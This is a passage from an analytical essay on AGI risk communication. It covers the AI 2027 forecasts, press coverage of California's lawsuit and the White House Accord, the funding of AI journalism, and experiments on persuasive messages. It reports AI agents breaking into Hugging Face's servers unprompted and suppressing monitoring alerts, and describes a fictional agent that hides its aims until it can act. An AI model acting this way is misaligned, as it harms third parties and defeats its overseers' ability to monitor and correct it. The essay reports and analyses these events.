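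The story supports both readings. Fear of China drives almost every bad decision in it, and only American AI ever turns out to be safe, so a reader could easily conclude that safety and American victory are the same thing. But the United States is winning in the ending where everyone dies. China's leader, frightened by his own experts, offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause, and the US president turns him down. The story's answer to Vance's question is therefore that China would have paused. This is not evidence of what China's real leaders would do, but a reader who finishes this ending fearing only a Chinese victory has misunderstood it.

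The lack of a recommendation probably made such readings easier. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had promised to set out their policies later, and they released their main plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, 15 months after the scenario. Until then, a reader who already favored a policy on China could treat the story as support for it.

### The cost of a year in the title

The year 2027 was the writers' mode for AGI, meaning the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were later. A kitchen renovation can have the same pattern. The sixth week may be the most likely one for the builder to finish, with only an even chance that the kitchen will be ready by the ninth, because delays can be long and nobody finishes in a day. Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's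 complicated".

Always picking the likeliest next step made the story in *AI 2027* fast. If a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had a 30% chance of happening, a writer using this method would leave out all three. But if they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 66%, and any of them could delay AI. Max Harms wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that, as far as he knew, nobody involved expected things to go as fast as the story.

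AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
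| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

When the group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the predicted catastrophe had been delayed. *Inc* used the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", and added that he was changing his timeline. Kokotajlo had not predicted that, and even in the scenario people are alive and mostly delighted in 2028. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode with newer figures that were not modes, and attributed a result based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo. Such mistakes can make a forecast seem to have changed much more than it did. Lifland's January median is about eight years later than the year in the title, whereas Kokotajlo's own median had moved by less than three.

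The group accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old median forecasts prominently. It had already added a note to the website in November 2025 saying that nobody knows exactly when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo has since said that another title he considered, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. That title would have been less open to mockery in 2028, though it might have drawn less attention when the scenario came out in 2025.

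Later revisions moved the forecasts earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term marks the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August 2026 the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again, though it now assumes that no government slows AI down.

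### How the scenario compares with 2026

Dates also let people check a forecast, which nobody can yet do with the prediction in Yudkowsky and Soares's title. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group put the figure at 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. The range is only a rough guide, because the group was grading its own forecasts and had dropped some older predictions.

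The section on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", which describes what happened well. Revenue grew faster than the group expected. The scenario gave OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion for 2026. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July, so the larger of the two was earning at a rate of at least $50 billion a year. AI's measured help to programmers lags the scenario, partly because the group now thinks AI was helping less in 2025 than it had assumed, according to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts.

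AI 2027 has so far been least accurate in its plot about China. In the story, the Chinese government starts taking AGI seriously in mid-2026, merges the research of its AI companies and builds them a giant protected data centre. The group concluded in August that this had not happened. Its forecast of the technical gap was nearly right, at six months compared with the roughly seven it now measures. Readers who took the scenario as a warning about China were therefore relying on one of its weaker forecasts.

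AI agents caused trouble earlier than in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 could hack into other computers and copy itself, and Agent-4 later behaves well in public because it has more to gain by waiting. OpenAI's real agents were actually hacking other companies by July 2026. They were much less capable and much less discreet than Agent-4, which gave people a warning that the characters in the scenario never get.

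### The four percent forecast

AI 2027 forecasts that only 4% of Americans will name AI when Gallup's monthly poll asks for the country's most important problem in 2027, even with AI that can hack as well as experts. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought this underestimated how angry people would be. Soon after publication, the AI Futures Project answered that companies would keep the scariest abilities secret, and that it is hard for any issue to score high in the poll. Only 1% had just named climate change, which worries a great many people.

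The 4% figure presumably applies to the months before the leak in the story, because the share in the story reaches 20% by October 2027. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a similar share by January 2028, with a combined estimate of 19.3% in *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025).

So far even 4% looks high. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate entry for AI, but 1% of Americans named "advancement of computers/technology" in September 2026. The AI Futures Project calls public concern its biggest predictive error, but wonders whether it chose the wrong measure. It may have, since the question ranks AI against every other national problem, and someone who fears losing a job to AI might say "jobs".

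The jump to 20% in AI 2027 depends on people reacting strongly once they learn that a company has lost control of its AI. OpenAI admitted at the end of July 2026 that its agents had hacked other companies. Gallup's figure was below 0.5% that month and 1% in August and September.

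## Reporting on laws, regulators and courts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models, without anyone telling them to. Gallup's respondents hardly reacted to the news, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16. Seven weeks before the lawsuit, six AI companies and President Trump had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety promises. On December 3, the companies agreed to dates for keeping some of those promises.

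Both events suit a policy-centred narrative because the main actors are a state, a court and a White House task force. The headlines and opening lines of eight reports show how some journalists covered them. This small sample is only an illustration, and other newsrooms may have covered the events quite differently.

### A lawsuit over a break-in

Four news reports on California's lawsuit against OpenAI presented the state's case, and none began with Sam Altman. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), for the Associated Press, began with Bonta's aim of forcing OpenAI to change its business practices. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), for NPR, led with the state's investigation and its claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)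 named Bonta and gave his explanation for the hack, a lack of safeguards. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) opened with the state and the danger to the public.

Two of the four used the word "rogue", which suggests that a disobedient machine is to blame. Courts often hold people responsible for harm they should have foreseen, such as the owner of a dog that has bitten before, so a reader who remembers the word "foreseeable" is more likely to think the company neglected a duty.

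Of the four reports, Boone's gave the most detail about what OpenAI might have to do. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change how it operates and give up any profits from practices he considers risky. He calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that harms or endangers the public, such as a factory that pollutes a river. He also says OpenAI deceived people about how safe its models were. The openings of the other three reports made clear who was accusing whom, but not what Bonta wanted the court to do.

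OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards. He has a point, because an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to run the same risks. That is an argument for a law that covers all of them, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI.

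Readers also have to remember that a court has yet to judge the accusations in a lawsuit. Some of Bonta's accusations are based on OpenAI's own publications. For example, according to Boone, OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other accusations are harder to assess from a short report. The AI-written summary above The Straits Times article mentions "80 known incidents" without explaining what counts as an incident.

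### An accord with six companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord on September 29. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* cover the signing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (a Reuters story) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) cover the December deadlines.

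| Report | Leads with | What a reader could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robles | The White House | The government would rather work with AI companies than regulate them |
| Open Magazine | Company leaders | The companies have promised audits, and binding rules may follow |
| The Jerusalem Post | A task force and a deadline | The government has told AI companies to hire an outside auditor |
| Stan | What the companies will do | AI companies will hire outside auditors, and more dates follow in January |

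The September reports give nearly opposite impressions of whether a law is coming. Robles reports that the vice president praised working with companies "instead of regulating" them, while Open Magazine says the White House was considering making the framework binding. Both can be true if the government hadn't decided, but someone who read only one report would not see that possibility.

In December, the headline in The Jerusalem Post made the deadline sound like an order, but the companies had agreed to it. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the Accord has no penalty for missing the deadline. The dates are still an improvement on September's promises, because on January 1 a reporter can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

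None of the four openings explains what an auditor should look for, so a reader can't judge whether auditors are enough. Headlines about Roose's book had the opposite fault, mentioning rogue AI but not what anyone might do about it. The lawsuit produced more complete stories because it involved both a specific harm and a proposed remedy.

The Accord's name could also mislead people. Arnold & Porter's "What's In A Name?" (November 2026) explains that an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. A reader of Bostrom might reasonably think the companies had signed an agreement about machines far smarter than people, when it covers the models they already sell.

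### Why such stories are harder to tell

An accord can be harder to dramatize than a feud between two executives, because it begins with a document and its main characters are offices whose holders change. The story also moves slowly. Readers had to remember a ceremony in September to see why a date in December mattered, and a lawsuit can last for years and end in a settlement that leaves the dispute unexplained.

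When a safety rule works, there may be nothing to report. If an inspector closes a cracked bridge in time, there is no collapse to cover. Journalists will find it just as hard to make a front-page story of an auditor who persuades a company to delay a dangerous model, especially if the company keeps the audit private.

Policy stories also lose accuracy more easily when people retell them. Someone can leave a few details out of the story of Altman and his board and still convey that a chief executive's colleagues stopped trusting him. But leaving out "voluntary" makes the Accord sound like a law, and leaving out "alleges" makes Bonta's complaint sound like a verdict. Reporters may also know fewer people who can explain such details, given how rarely AI coverage cites politicians and officials.

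News organisations seldom publish how many people read each article, so it is hard to compare the audience for an article about a lawsuit with the audience for a profile of Altman. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* says that studies have found negative headlines attract far more attention. If so, an article about a lawsuit should do reasonably well because it has a victim and an accusation, unlike one about a schedule for hiring auditors.

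### Does talk of AGI crowd out ordinary regulation?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thinks AGI makes ordinary policy harder to discuss. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promised benefits are so large and vague that they outrank every other goal. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate damage from data centres by arguing that people would never cooperate well enough to stop climate change, so AGI offered the best chance. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to discuss treaties or aid for people who have lost their homes.

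AI Now says the idea of a race to AGI also gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect their citizens. It blames both warnings about extinction and promises of abundance for making AI look all-powerful. It argues that the warnings also encourage a race to keep the technology from China and reduce a broad subject to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

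The argument is also about who counts as an expert. A nurse knows what happens on a ward when a machine raises a false alarm, and should have a say in how a hospital uses AI. When the subject is AGI, people treat engineers as the authorities on medicine too, and the nurse as someone whose job may disappear.

The Accord fits AI Now's account fairly well, because an administration that talks about superintelligence chose voluntary promises, and its vice president said he preferred them to regulation. California's lawsuit fits it badly. AI agents escaping human control is close to the kind of danger AI Now thinks distracts governments, yet it led Attorney General Bonta to use an old and ordinary part of the law. AI Now could correctly reply that Bonta acted on something that had happened, not on a prediction, but people who had read the predictions were better prepared to understand what had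 happened.

AI Now's historical comparison is also dated. The institute points out that the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a military AI programme, partly out of fear of Japan, and that the programme failed to meet its own goals. Today's companies may be wasting money too, but their systems write software and prove theorems, so governments can no longer assume that the technology will disappoint.

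### Taking institutions and AI seriously

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, share AI Now's interest in institutions but not its doubts about the technology. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect society to change more slowly because people and organisations take time to adapt. Even in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which Morris put under Normalcy, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that calling AI normal did not mean understating its impact.

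Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to capable AI changing society. They say many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and use them to defend the status quo. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, for people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

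In medicine, an enthusiast might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might answer that trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right but should also ask whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe. A journalist could write a good article about that question by focusing on a drug regulator.

They propose a mixture of defences against AI's dangers. Giving AI the right goals is one, but they think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on restricting them to a few trusted groups.

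The July break-in is an awkward case for this view because Hugging Face had not chosen to run OpenAI's agents on its servers, so organisations' slow adoption of AI did not protect it. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly answer that this is why they want resilience, since better security might have kept the agents out. Better security works against agents up to a certain level of ability, but whether it would work against much stronger ones depends on how dangerous AI becomes, and we can't determine that by studying institutions.

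### Judging the danger first

Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* puts the danger before the regulation in its title, and there is a good case for that order. Courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt. That is acceptable if people can survive the harms AI causes and be compensated for them, because companies become more careful after each lawsuit. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the worst harm would kill everyone, and no court could respond to it afterward.

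Two people can agree on how well a rule works and still disagree about whether to pass it, because they disagree about the size of the danger. Suppose a rule removes a tenth of the chance of a catastrophe. If that chance is 10%, the rule lowers it by one percentage point, which would justify enormous spending. If it is 0.1%, the rule lowers it by a hundredth of a point, and a country might reasonably spend the money on hospitals instead.

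The same disagreement underlies arguments about how drastic the response should be. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by oliviahelens, argues that their essay appeals to people because they want it to be true, and that good governance requires admitting how different AI may be. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) calls for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also mentions an open letter in which Yoshua Bengio asked employees of leading AI companies to consider leaving, and connects it with efforts to give regulation time to catch up. Someone who expects AI to change society slowly would think regulators already have that time.

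Journalists can't cover AGI regulation properly without also covering the danger it is meant to address. A journalist who reports that six companies will hire auditors should also explain what might go wrong without them, and whether an auditor could spot it.

But regulators can act before they finish judging the danger, because some rules make sense at almost any level of risk. A city can require smoke alarms without knowing which house will burn, and a government can likewise require AI companies to report promptly when their systems escape or attack someone. These reports would also give people the evidence they need to decide whether stricter rules are worth imposing.

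### Who pays for the reporting?

Reading court filings and regulations takes time, and many newsrooms are short of money. Some accept help from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that pays journalists to work for other organisations. Its fellows get three months of training, then nine months in a newsroom, according to the Center's *Fellowship*. Hosts have included *Time*, Bloomberg, NBC News and *The Verge*.

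Most of Tarbell's money comes from people who worry about advanced AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of grants, puts the total at about $26 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) provided 89% of that. It gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The arrangement became a public dispute after NBC News reported in 2025 that OpenAI had legally threatened nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained to NBC about who paid the reporter, not about the reporting. Tarbell paid the reporter, and one of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a note about the connection. By Manifund's figures, the institute has given Tarbell $150,000,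 less than 1% of its funding, but readers should have known about the connection from the start.

Critics say newsrooms are accepting free labour and letting donors promote an ideology. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found AI safety and regulation among the most common subjects. It also noted that NBC announced major layoffs a month after taking on its fellow. In *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover*, Bolt (2026) accused *Time* of hiding funding ties behind "AI alarmism".

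The newspaper's list of topics weakens its case. It includes chatbots that may encourage self-harm, faked videos, biased models, cheating and the energy that data centres use. These are mostly present harms, not the extinction risks that the donors might have wanted reporters to cover. Critics of effective altruism often accuse the movement of neglecting present harms.

People at Bloomberg, NBC News and the company that owns *The Verge* told Tani that their own editors direct the fellows' work, though they would not say so on the record. An executive at another newsroom that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy". Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said the center never chooses assignments or angles, and Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. Tani credits the fellows with real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but still thinks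 editors should hesitate before taking reporters from a group with a point of view. (Semafor, which published the article, had briefly taken one itself.)

These replies overlook donors' influence over which subjects get covered. If a donor pays for a reporter on AI and not for one on housing, the newspaper will print more about AI, even if the donor never reads a draft. This is agenda-setting, and keeping donors away from the articles doesn't prevent it. Tarbell has said as much in a recruiting notice, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, which tells candidates that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". This influence doesn't make the articles wrong, and the subject probably deserves the attention, but editors should admit that someone else helped to choose it.

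Some of the money is also linked to Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor. In November 2026 the website ZeroHedge alleged that the Omidyar Network, another Anthropic investor, had given $50,000 to a writer whom the *New York Times* had just hired to cover AI. It also alleged that the newspaper did not mention this beside the writer's article on Anthropic's staff. The Chinese news site Ifeng repeated the allegation in *Anthropic investor reported to have funded a New York Times columnist* (2026), but noted that there was no direct evidence of interference. The Omidyar Network said that the journalists it supports have complete editorial independence.

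The Pulitzer Center, another funder of journalism, has different concerns. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* says that large technology companies are "capturing media through grantmaking" and spreading stories about extinction. The center gives each of its nine fellows up to $25,000 to investigate subjects such as surveillance and data centres.

AI companies also fund newsrooms, though mostly to use AI rather than to report on it. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to more than 50 news organisations (*Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms*), and the Lenfest Institute (2025) announced that OpenAI and Microsoft would support AI projects at five more, including ProPublica. A newsroom that depends on a company's software and money might hesitate to investigate it, so the same disclosure rules should apply.

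Tarbell is becoming a much larger funder. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. It had committed only about $400,000 in the previous four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The new fund's priorities include how AI companies influence politics and regulation, so it could lead to more of the reporting that is hardest to pay for.

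Its first grants show that famous people still have a strong pull. NPR received $250,000 for a desk that covers AI, politics, money and power, while *Machine Gods*, Roose's podcast, received $480,000, nearly twice as much. NPR (2026) had announced that the show would cover policy and give audiences access to "the leaders actively shaping the future of technology".

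## Experiments on what headlines and messages change

Donors and editors help decide which stories people see, but they can only guess how those stories affect beliefs. Comparing news coverage with opinion polls doesn't show whether the coverage changed readers' opinions, because editors also choose stories that suit their readers. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read different texts. If the groups are large, they will be similar beforehand, so any difference in beliefs afterwards probably comes from the text.

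Several researchers have run experiments on how texts about AI affect readers. Most of the texts were short, so they are more like the headlines and summaries through which people hear about a book than the book itself.

### The claim that extinction is a distraction

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and unconstructive, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay responding to it.

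Critics explain the distraction in different ways. Some, like the writer of an opinion piece in Undark, blame AI executives, who find it cheaper to discuss a hypothetical threat than to fix present harms. Others point to the stories themselves. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had put "wonderful stories" in their books. The expert said these stories make the risk from AGI easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

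Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about catastrophic AI risk distract ordinary readers from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group saw five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another group saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

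Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating, compared with seeing no headlines.

| What people rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
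| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest don't change. The effect is modest, but it came from only five headlines.

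In the last four rows, one figure is negative and the rest are positive, whereas all should be negative if catastrophe headlines distracted people from present harms. The positive figures are as one might expect, since someone who has just read that AI is dangerous has little reason to think better of it in other ways.

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual standard of evidence, three or four of those would appear to succeed by luck even if headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. Afterward, only the increases of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were still clearly distinguishable from chance.

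The fall of 0.42 points in the May experiment narrowly missed statistical significance. Its adjusted p-value, roughly the probability of so large a result if the headlines had no effect, was 0.051, and the usual cutoff is 0.05. That cutoff is only a convention, so the result is some evidence for distraction, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. June's figures put the true effect probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. "Do not distract" therefore means that Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern and can rule out a large one, at least in the minutes after people read the headlines, though they did not prove that the effect was zero.

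People in the June experiment thought catastrophe less likely than present harms, but they rated its impact about the same. That is strange if they were imagining the end of humanity. Perhaps they were picturing something milder, or perhaps the ten-point scale left them too little room to rate extinction much higher after they had given biased hiring an eight.

### Attention is scarcer than concern

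Hoes and Gilardi did not study how editors and lawmakers choose between problems when time and staff are limited. A person can rate two problems 8 out of 10, but a newspaper with one AI reporter can't cover both at once, and a legislature can hold only so many hearings. Editors' choices also affect the public, as Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) showed when they demonstrated agenda-setting by television in *Experimental Demonstrations of the “Not-So-Minimal” Consequences of Television News Programs*. Hoes qualified her claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

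*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers the political version of the distraction claim, which is that talk of extinction makes politicians concentrate on future AI and therefore neglect present harms. It finds this claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or even grown as talk of extinction has increased.

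That is reassuring, but ChatGPT drew attention to almost everything about AI, and present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. We can't test this because we can't observe 2023 without the open letters. Still, people who make the distraction claim should be able to name a law or an investigation that failed because of the distraction. Arvind Narayanan, who once made the claim, has since said he was wrong. He thinks people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms have often helped each other politically, despite their reluctance to work together.

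### What happens when people read the argument

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls that tested whether arguments for AI risk change people's estimates of that risk. About 570 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". Each then read one argument, said how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

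AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument close to the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One counterargument is that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 65% gave the same estimate again, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Chance could easily explain much of the difference between the roughly 100 people who raised their estimate and the 75 who lowered it.

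AI Impacts' first poll printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people polled, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. A split between lowering and raising at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries. But the sample was small, and AI Impacts ran its polls one after another instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, so the polls may have differed in other ways.

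If the result is real, it matters a lot for books, because a review often gives readers a short version of the argument followed immediately by the reviewer's objections, the same order those 40 people saw. The author's replies usually appear only in the book. One reader of the AI Impacts results suggested testing this by printing a response after each counterargument. The Harvard book talk was a little like that, because Nate Soares could answer objections as they came up. Kestin and Soares found that estimates of the risk rose, but that audience had chosen to attend, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

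The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction. They had initially given an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so many of them learned that the experts were less worried than they were. A commenter suggested that participants moved their estimates towards the experts' figure, which would be sensible. Journalists who quote such a figure to alarm their readers may be reassuring some of them.

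These answers were also rather noisy, and AI Impacts itself calls the work "small and scrappy". One person called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. People who answered by clicking on a range gave lower estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number. As a check, AI Impacts showed some participants an "argument" for extinction that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11, but it did poorly at raising their estimates, which suggests that people's opinion of an argument is a bad guide to whether it changed their minds.

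### Longer texts and lasting effects

Most of these studies questioned people right after they read the material, when they could still remember it and perhaps guess what the researchers hoped to hear. An older experiment questioned people again a month later. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes how Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about the risks of AI, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether people live in a computer simulation.

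Concern about AI rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four AI essays differed in length and style, but none was significantly more persuasive than the others.

The effect lasted longer than one might expect, but there are reasons for caution. More than a third of those who completed the first survey did not complete the second. The readers already liked Alexander's writing enough to follow his blog, and one of them pointed out that people may have reported more concern out of politeness. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate, so the experiment provides little evidence about newcomers.

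Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, also used longer texts. They wanted to test the common complaint that describing AI as if it were human misleads people about what it can do. They took seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about language models or recommendation systems and wrote two versions of each set. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

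In a single session, the wording made almost no difference to what 718 people thought about AI. Hou and colleagues warn that years of exposure to such language might still have an effect.

Another 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet, which contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. People also had less faith that testing could make AI safe, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, which could explain some of the change.

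The packet clearly made participants think worse of AI, but the evidence was too weak to show whether it changed their fear of losing control of AI, the danger most closely tied to AGI. The study measured this fear by how far participants agreed with statements such as one that people may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. A poll that asks only whether AI is good or bad for society would pick up the decline in opinion but would not measure fear of losing control.

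### Believing a risk and acting on it

A person can accept that AI might kill everyone and still do nothing about it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's master's research at Oxford, compared several steps between belief and action. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about catastrophic AI, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent the catastrophe, a mixture of the two, or nothing.

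The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. 9% of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of people who read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. People who had read about possible solutions were more likely to think regulation would work.

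Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. Johanna calls her study "highly imperfect", and she tested only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone may explain how well an article did. Her result on regulation is still plausible, and it suggests that stories that mention rogue AI without any remedy may raise alarm without giving people a reason to think a law would help.

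In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which warnings would move people to act. They are campaigners, two of them from the Seismic Foundation, who say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They also think the danger of extinction is real. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six topics: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

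Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This format prevents respondents from calling every message very important. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of the six.

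Trippenbach and colleagues offer some explanations from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. On this account, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets people's attention and then makes them defensive. As further evidence, they note that Americans hardly ever searched the internet for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the news reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

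The explanations are reasonable, but the message test didn't check them. It measured only which messages people preferred to others. A message about extinction can lose to one about jobs and still be more effective than no message. That would reconcile this test with Johanna's, since she compared her articles with no article. The test also took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so messages about losing control of AI may seem less abstract now.

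The test also didn't measure action, since nobody had to sign a petition or call a member of Congress. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their worries to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that tested best might lead many people to retrain but few to contact their legislators.

Even if messages about jobs and children led to political action, voters would probably ask for laws about jobs and children. A rule that keeps chatbots away from 12-year-olds may be a good idea, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will create demand for broader rules, and they may be right, since politicians who start regulating an industry often learn more about it. They haven't tested whether the demand would spread.

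A trial that Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered in June, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, may provide better evidence about jobs. They planned to show 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, technology helping workers, or an unrelated subject. The outcomes include support for AI regulation, but the registration contains no results.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

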